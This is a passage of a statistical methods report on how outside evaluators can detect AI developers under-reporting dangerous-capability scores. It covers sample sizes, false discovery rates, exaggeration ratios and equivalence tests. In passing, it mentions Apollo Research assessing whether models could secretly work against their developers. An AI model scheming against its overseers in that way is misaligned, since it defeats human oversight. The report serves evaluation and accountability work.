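The sample-size formula assumes that paired differences are independent, but a developer's scores share sources of error. The same team usually runs the tests, with similar prompts and scaffolds from one release to the next. If the scaffold suits the developer's models unusually well, all of the developer's scores will be high compared with an outsider's. A developer may also use one of its own models to grade the answers, and any bias in that grader then affects every score it produces. The outsider's tools can also introduce shared error if they work better with one company's models than with another's.

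The within-developer correlation measures how alike the paired differences from one developer are. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. It also equals the share of the total variance that comes from what a developer's scores have in common. No one seems to have measured it for dangerous-capability tests, so the example below assumes a value of 0.3.

Suppose eight developers each publish six evaluation reports with 15 scores apiece, and the outsider re-runs every test:

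8 × 6 × 15 = 720 scores

With a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance of a single difference is 25. Of this, 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 is common to all of a developer's scores, and the other 17.5 varies from score to score. Averaging over 720 scores divides the second part by 720. But the data contain only eight values of the common part, one for each developer, so averaging divides it by eight:

variance of the average = 7.5 / 8 + 17.5 / 720 = 0.94 + 0.02 = 0.96

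Almost all of the remaining variance is differences between developers. The effective sample size is the number of independent scores that would give the same variance, which is 25 / 0.96, or about 26. The usual formula gives the same answer:

effective sample size = number of scores / (1 + (scores per developer − 1) × correlation)

= 720 / (1 + 89 × 0.3) = 720 / 27.7 ≈ 26

The minimum detectable bias is 2.8 × 5 / √26, or about 2.7 points. This is slightly too low because the outsider estimates the variation between developers from only eight of them. The t correction raises it to about 3.2 points. If she had treated all 720 scores as independent, she would have expected to detect a bias as small as 0.5 points (original calculations).

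The correlation is the weakest input, so it is worth varying. The table keeps the 720 scores and the 5-point standard deviation (original calculations).

| Within-developer correlation | Effective sample size | Minimum detectable bias (points) | With t correction for eight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 73 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 26 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

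Even a correlation of 0.1 removes nine-tenths of the apparent sample.

Doubling the number of scores from each developer, to 1,440 in total, raises the effective sample size only from 26.0 to 26.3. With a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size for eight developers cannot exceed 8 / 0.3, or about 27, however many scores they publish. Doubling the number of developers to 16 raises the effective sample size to 52 and lowers the minimum detectable bias from 2.7 to 1.9 points, before the t correction.

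For the same reason, the outsider loses little by leaving out uninformative scores. Suppose five of the 15 scores in each report are saturated and three concern a threshold that the developer has already declared reached. Dropping those eight leaves 336 scores with an effective size of 25 and raises the minimum detectable bias from 2.7 to 2.8 points. Keeping them does more harm, because if the developers lowered the other seven scores by 5 points each, the average over all 15 would fall by only 7/15 × 5, or 2.3 points, and the test would probably miss it (original calculations).

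Eight developers is optimistic, since some may not run such tests and the earlier table includes only three companies. Those three averaged six launches each, the same as in the example. With three developers and 270 scores, the effective sample size is about 10, which gives a minimum detectable bias of 4.5 points. The t correction for so few developers doubles this to about 9 points (original calculations). An outsider with only these three companies therefore could not tell whether developers in general under-report by 5 points.

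None of these figures includes an error that affects every comparison, so the outsider still needs the limit C on set-up differences.

### Accusing one developer

A regulator or journalist may care more about one company than about the industry. Bias is then much harder to detect, because the common part cannot be averaged across developers.

In the example, the common part has a variance of 7.5, or a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Suppose it comes entirely from a persistent difference in set-up between the company and the outsider. If the company is honest but has a worse scaffold than the outsider, its scores will be a few points lower than hers in every release. With 90 scores, the standard error of the company's average is √(7.5 + 17.5 / 90), or 2.8 points, and the minimum detectable bias is about 7.8. With 900 scores it is 7.7, which is about as low as it can go with any number of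 scores (original calculations).

Even this assumes she knows that persistent differences have a standard deviation of 2.7 points. She can't learn this figure from one company's scores, so she would have to compare several other companies and assume they report honestly. If she estimated it from seven of them, the minimum detectable bias would rise to about 9 points.

The outlook improves if set-up differences change with every release. A company might rebuild its scaffold for each model, so that it does better than the outsider's in one release and worse in the next. Suppose these errors are independent between releases, have a standard deviation of 5 points and affect all scores in a release equally. Each release then counts as one observation, and detecting a 3-point bias takes

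(2.8 × 5 / 3)² ≈ 22 releases

The number of scores in each report makes no difference under this assumption. The table shows how many years 22 releases would take at the rates in the earlier tally (original calculations).

| Developer | Releases in the past year | Years to reach 22 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 4.4 |
| Google | 2 | 11 |

Collecting enough results from Anthropic looks feasible, although the wait would extend to almost three years if Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were left out because they were weaker than models the company had already assessed. Collecting enough from Google would take more than a decade. The waits may also grow if releases slow down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that new safety requirements are slowing its releases, and the company has held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

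A company can also change how it reports while the outsider waits. If it started to under-report by 3 points halfway through the 22 releases, the average bias would be only 1.5 points, and detecting that would take 87 releases. She could test only the later releases if she knew when the change happened, for instance because a new policy made crossing a threshold more burdensome for the company.

The two assumptions, that the set-up difference stays fixed and that it changes completely with each release, are extremes. The truth is probably in between, since companies improve their tools but tend to keep the same staff and methods. Waiting for more releases would help somewhat, but less than the table suggests.

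### New outside testers

Several new arrangements for outside testing began in 2026. To supply a paired difference, a tester has to run an evaluation that the developer also ran, on the same model, and publish the score. Most of the new arrangements don't require this.

Governments now see many models before the public does. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* describes a US order from June 2026 that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were reportedly already giving the government early access, and Meta was the only one that hadn't agreed to. This covers more developers than the three in the tally, and the outsider needs more developers above all. But early access for officials adds to her sample only if they publish scores. The UK's AI Security Institute does publish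 scores, but often for its own tasks, such as the simulated networks on which it tested Mythos Preview. If the developer hasn't run the same tasks, she can't calculate the difference between its scores and the institute's.

Companies also hire specialist testers. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026), the security lab Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol performed slightly better than GPT-5.5 on realistic hacking tests, especially long and complex ones. Such a finding can support or contradict a developer's conclusion, but "slightly better" isn't a number that can be averaged. Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5 likewise describes external findings on AI research as consistent with its own conclusion.

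METR's risk assessments come closer to providing a paired comparison. Its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is on the same scale as the company's own threshold, but METR and Anthropic assessed different models, so their findings can't be paired. Even if they could, one comparison a year would give an outsider very little statistical power to detect bias.

The most ambitious arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside the company. Anthropic has given a six-person METR team the same access as employees, according to a security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that six people can't audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's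 Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and that the rules for access, reporting and funding are unsettled. A business partner's score is a weaker check on under-reporting than a score from a tester with no such ties.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November 2026. As thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they concentrate on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work:

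- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Apollo Research will spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- Transluce will review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

None of these projects is meant to re-run dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

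Transluce's project could still be a useful precedent, because Transluce will see the alignment tests and relevant results. An evaluator with the same access to dangerous-capability tests could list everything the company ran and check whether the published report leaves anything out, as medical researchers did using the drug regulator's file.

Outside testers have good reasons not to repeat a developer's tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes finding new ways to probe a model as one of the main benefits of third-party testing. A new test may reveal a danger that the developer missed, but it produces no paired difference. Newer tests may also be noisier. Anka Reuel, who co-led the work on *Evaluation Cards*, told NPR that moving from single models to larger systems and groups of agents adds "a lot more sources of variance".

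More overlap between developers' tests would make it easier for outsiders to reproduce them. In a review of GPT-5.5, thezvi proposed that every lab run all the tests that any lab runs. A developer's results on its own model would still not be independent, but an outsider could build one set-up for each test and use it for every company, instead of reconstructing a different suite for each.

Embedded evaluators could help most in the single-developer case, because they could re-run a test with the company's own scaffold, prompts and computing budget. If this cut the standard deviation of the persistent set-up difference from 2.7 points to an assumed 1 point, the minimum detectable bias for that company with 90 scores would fall from 7.8 points to about 3.1 (original calculation). The evaluators would also need to test whether the company's set-up matched the effort its report claimed, because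 repeating a weak set-up would reproduce its low score.

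## What a positive or a null result shows

With few developers and noisy scores, an outsider will often have to use a weak test, perhaps one with a 30% chance of detecting the bias she is looking for. A test's power still matters after it has found something, and *The N-Pact Factor*, a study of sample sizes in academic journals, calls the opposite belief a common misconception. A significant result from a weak test is more likely to be a false alarm than one from a strong test, and it tends to exaggerate the bias. A null result from a weak test is also poor evidence that the developers reported honestly.

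### How many flagged developers are biased

Suppose, for the sake of round numbers, that the outsider tests 1,000 developers and that one in five under-reports. Her test has 30% power and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest developer for low reporting. It flags 60 of the 200 biased developers and 40 of the 800 honest ones, so 60% of the flagged developers really are biased. In general,

share of flagged developers that are biased = power × base rate / (power × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

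where the base rate is the share of all developers that under-report. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used an equivalent formula to argue for the claim in his title. The table varies the base rate and the power (original calculations).

| Developers that under-report | Flagged developers that are biased, 30% power | Flagged developers that are biased, 80% power |
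|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 46% |
| 10% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 86% | 94% |

Nobody seems to have estimated the base rate for AI developers. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) applies the same reasoning to drug trials and treats the base rate as an ordinary frequency, because one can imagine testing a long series of candidate drugs. There are so few AI developers that the base rate is closer to a personal judgement. Readers who assume base rates of 5% and 50% will draw very different conclusions from the same flag.

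Passing the weak test is only slight evidence that a developer is honest. Of the 900 developers that pass, 140 (16%) are biased, compared with 20% of all developers tested. If the test had 80% power, 5% of those that pass would be biased.

The formula gives every flagged developer the same chance of being biased, although some results are much stronger than others. If all biased developers in the 30% example have the same true bias, a developer whose result only just crosses the cut-off has a 46% chance of being biased. At three standard errors from zero, the chance is 79% (original calculations). Colquhoun found a similar pattern in simulated experiments with about 80% power, half of which had a real effect. About 6% of all significant results were false positives, compared with 26% of those with p-values between 0.045 and 0.05.

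False alarms can come from flaws in a study as well as from chance. Ioannidis adds a term for findings that arise from such flaws, and the outsider can use it to account for set-up differences. Suppose these differences wrongly flag a tenth of the developers that would otherwise have passed. The test then flags 74 biased developers and 116 honest ones, and the share of flagged developers that are biased falls from 60% to 39%.

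Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, object that Ioannidis's model prevents any study from providing more than modest evidence. The example has the same limit. Even if the test caught every biased developer, a flag would raise the odds of bias only about sevenfold, because the test would also flag 14.5% of honest developers. This limit is too pessimistic for a 30-point gap, which few set-up differences could explain. It may be realistic for a gap of a few points, since collecting more pairs doesn't remove a set-up difference.

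Repeating the test helps if the second test is independent. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, show that replication raises the share of positive findings that are true. In the original example, a second test would flag 18 of the 60 biased developers again and 2 of the 40 honest ones, raising the share of flagged developers who are biased from 60% to 90%. But it would miss the other 42 biased developers. The second test needs a different set-up as well as new scores, because otherwise the same shortfall could cause the same false alarm again.

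### Testing many developers

If the outsider tests ten honest developers separately, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, as with the eight GPQA Diamond tests. Testing each of the ten developers at a 0.5% false positive rate keeps the chance of any false accusation at or below 5%.

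The correction makes real bias harder to detect. It reduces the power of a one-sided test from 80% to 46%, or from 30% to 7%. Restoring 80% power would require about 1.9 times as many pairs per developer (original calculations).

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed a less strict alternative in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all findings, counted as zero if there are none. To keep it at or below 5%, the outsider ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a cut-off of 5% × its rank / the number of tests. She finds the largest p-value that is at or below its cut-off, then flags that developer and every developer with a smaller p-value.

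The table shows both corrections applied to the four smallest of a set of invented p-values, one from each of ten developers. The other six are above 0.10.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

Without a correction, the outsider would flag four developers. Bonferroni leaves one, and Benjamini-Hochberg leaves three.

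In a simulation with 32 real effects of various sizes, Benjamini and Hochberg's method detected 65% of them on average, and Bonferroni's detected 42%. With only four tests, two of them of real effects, the rates were closer, at 70% and 62%. An outsider testing only a handful of developers would therefore gain less from using Benjamini and Hochberg's method instead of Bonferroni's.

The choice also depends on what she does with the results. If she is deciding which companies to investigate further, a few false leads are tolerable. If she plans to name companies publicly, each false accusation does harm even when the others are correct, so Bonferroni seems more suitable. Neither correction deals with the base rate. Colquhoun (2015) points out in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)* that such corrections leave the p-value unchanged when there is only one test.

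The outsider has to count every comparison she made, including those she doesn't publish. Chandrahas, for example, corrected for all 36 pairwise comparisons implied by a published ranking of nine language models, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. All three would have been significant without the correction (original calculation).

### Why significant estimates are too large

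In the first example, the outsider's two-sided test had a standard error of 2 points and only 17% power to detect a 2-point bias. Its cut-off was 3.92 points, so any significant estimate would be at least 1.96 times the size of the true bias.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio. It is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect. The table gives this ratio for a standard error of 2 points, calculated for this report with a formula from *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020).

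| True bias (points) | Power | Average significant estimate (points) | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 17% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 52% | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| 5.6 | 80% | 6.3 | 1.1 |

The average significant estimate hardly changes as the true bias rises from 1 to 4 points, so an outsider who reports a 5-point bias from this test has learned little about the true size of the bias. The direction of the estimate is more reliable, but with a true bias of 1 point, about 9% of significant estimates would still have the wrong sign.

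Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey in which 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. Earlier research suggested that the true difference was well under 1 percentage point. Even if it were 1 point, a statistically significant result from a survey of that size would overstate the difference about eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of having the wrong sign.

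Van Zwet and Cator prove that the exaggeration grows as power falls. It also grows as the cut-off becomes stricter, so correcting for multiple tests makes it worse. With a true bias of 2 points, a Bonferroni correction for ten developers raises the exaggeration ratio from 2.5 to 3.2. Without the correction, the 95% confidence intervals around significant estimates would contain the true 2-point bias only 84% of the time (original calculations).

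An exaggerated estimate can then make the follow-up study too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes this problem in medicine, where researchers use an inflated first result to choose the size of the next trial. The outsider's standard error of 2 came from 16 scores with a standard deviation of 8. If she takes a 5-point estimate at face value, she will plan for 21 new scores. Detecting the true 2-point bias would take 126, and a study with 21 scores would have only 21% power to detect it (original calculations). The follow-up would probably miss the bias, and the developer could cite it as a failed replication.

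One remedy is to shrink the estimate towards zero. If developers' true biases form a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, van Zwet and Cator's formula gives

shrunken estimate = estimate × τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

If τ and the standard error are both 2 points, a 5-point estimate shrinks to 2.5 points. The result depends on τ, which nobody has measured for AI developers.

Statisticians disagree about how useful the exaggeration ratio is. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that it helps neither to design studies nor to interpret them. He would rather teach researchers about critical effect sizes, the smallest estimates that can be significant. Gelman replied that the ratio is useful for understanding what happens when people select results for significance, which an outsider would do by publishing only significant findings. Still, the critical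 effect size, 3.92 points here, is easier to report because it doesn't require a guess about the true bias.

### When the test finds no bias

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no bias, but they may also be compatible with a large one. For example, Epoch AI's eight separate null results on GPQA Diamond don't show that each developer's bias is small.

To show that a bias is small, the outsider needs an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the bias is large enough to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual version. The outsider first chooses a margin, the smallest bias that would matter, such as 3 points. She then tests two hypotheses, that the developer reports at least 3 points low and that it reports at least 3 points high, with a one-sided test for each. If she rejects both at the 5% level, she can claim that the bias is under 3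 points in either direction. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the bias lies between −3 and +3 points.

If the true bias is zero, the number of independent pairs needed for 80% power is

n = ((1.645 + 1.28) × s / m)²

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and m is the margin. The 1.645 comes from the one-sided tests. The 1.28 replaces the usual 0.84 because the average can stray too far in either direction, so the 20% chance of failure is split between two tails. With s at 5 points and m at 3, the formula gives 23.8, or about 24 pairs. Allowing for the need to estimate s raises this to about 26.

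That is only slightly more than the 22 pairs needed to detect a 3-point bias, but the number grows quickly if the developer has a small bias. Showing that the bias is under 3 points takes about 39 pairs if the true bias is 1 point and about 155 if it is 2 points. If the outsider wants to rule out only low reporting, one test is enough, and it takes 18 pairs if the developer has no bias (original calculations).

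She can run both the ordinary test and the equivalence test, which gives four possible outcomes. The table uses invented averages, with a standard deviation of 5 points and an equivalence margin of 3 points.

| Pairs | Average difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | −0.5 | −2.2 to +1.2 | −2.5 to +1.5 | No bias found, and any bias is under 3 points |
| 24 | −1.8 | −3.5 to −0.1 | −3.8 to +0.2 | No bias found, but it could exceed 3 points |
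| 24 | −4.0 | −5.7 to −2.3 | −6.0 to −2.0 | Bias found, and it could exceed 3 points |
| 100 | −1.5 | −2.3 to −0.7 | −2.5 to −0.5 | Bias found, but it is under 3 points |

A developer could describe both of the first two results as "no significant bias", but only the −0.5 result supports a claim that the developer's scores are accurate to within 3 points.

These conclusions assume that set-up differences average zero. If those differences could shift the average by up to 1 point either way, the outsider would have to fit the interval inside a margin of 2 points instead of 3, which would take 54 pairs. If they could shift it by 3 points, no number of pairs would be enough (original calculations).

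The pairs also have to be independent. In the earlier example, 720 scores from eight developers had an effective sample size of 26. That would give somewhat less than 80% power to show that the average bias is under 3 points, because the outsider can estimate the spread from only eight developers.

The margin needs a justification too. Lakens suggests that researchers without a practical basis for a margin can use the smallest effect their resources allow them to detect. That would be too lenient here, since an outsider with very little data could choose 10 points and declare a developer's scores accurate. It is better to base the margin on the size of error that would change a decision, so a 3-point margin is too wide for a score 2 points below a threshold.

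### Discrepancy and intent

A significant result is evidence of a discrepancy between two sets of scores. In *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association explains that a small p-value can count against "the null hypothesis or the underlying assumptions". In a bias test, the assumptions include correctly matched model versions, independent pairs and set-ups that are equally good on average. A p-value of 0.02 therefore doesn't mean there is a 98% chance the developer is biased.

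Even if the outsider could rule out every other explanation for the discrepancy, she would know only that the developer published scores below what its claimed testing should have produced. With more scores, she could measure the shortfall more precisely, but she still wouldn't know whether it was deliberate.

Intentional bias is more plausible when scores are low only on tests where a high score would trigger new safeguards than when they are low on every test. But those tests may also be the hardest to run well. Stronger evidence would come from inside the company, such as logs of higher-scoring runs that it left out of the report, or messages about which result to publish.

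The outsider may also be biased, since an evaluator or journalist can benefit from exposing a company. Ioannidis argues that findings are less likely to be true in fields with strong financial interests or prejudices. This is another reason to fix the matching rules and the analysis in advance.

### What to report

Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose every hypothesis they explored, every decision about data collection, every analysis and every p-value. For a bias test, the report should include at least the following:

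- **The minimum detectable bias.** The outsider should calculate it from the standard error and give the confidence interval beside it. Gelman and Carlin warn that researchers often use power calculated after the fact as an "alibi" for null results. To avoid this, she should choose the bias she is looking for in advance instead of using the one she observed.
- **The assumed set-up difference.** She should give the limit C and her reasons for it, and calculate how small C would have to be for her conclusion to hold.
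- **The number of developers.** With a 5-point standard deviation, 24 independent pairs have a minimum detectable bias of 2.9 points. If they come from four developers with six pairs each and a within-developer correlation of 0.3, it rises to 4.5 points, even before the t correction (original calculations).
- **All tests run.** This includes tests that found nothing, evaluations she tried and abandoned, and pairs she dropped, with the reason for each, since a single pair can decide the result, as it did on GPQA Diamond.
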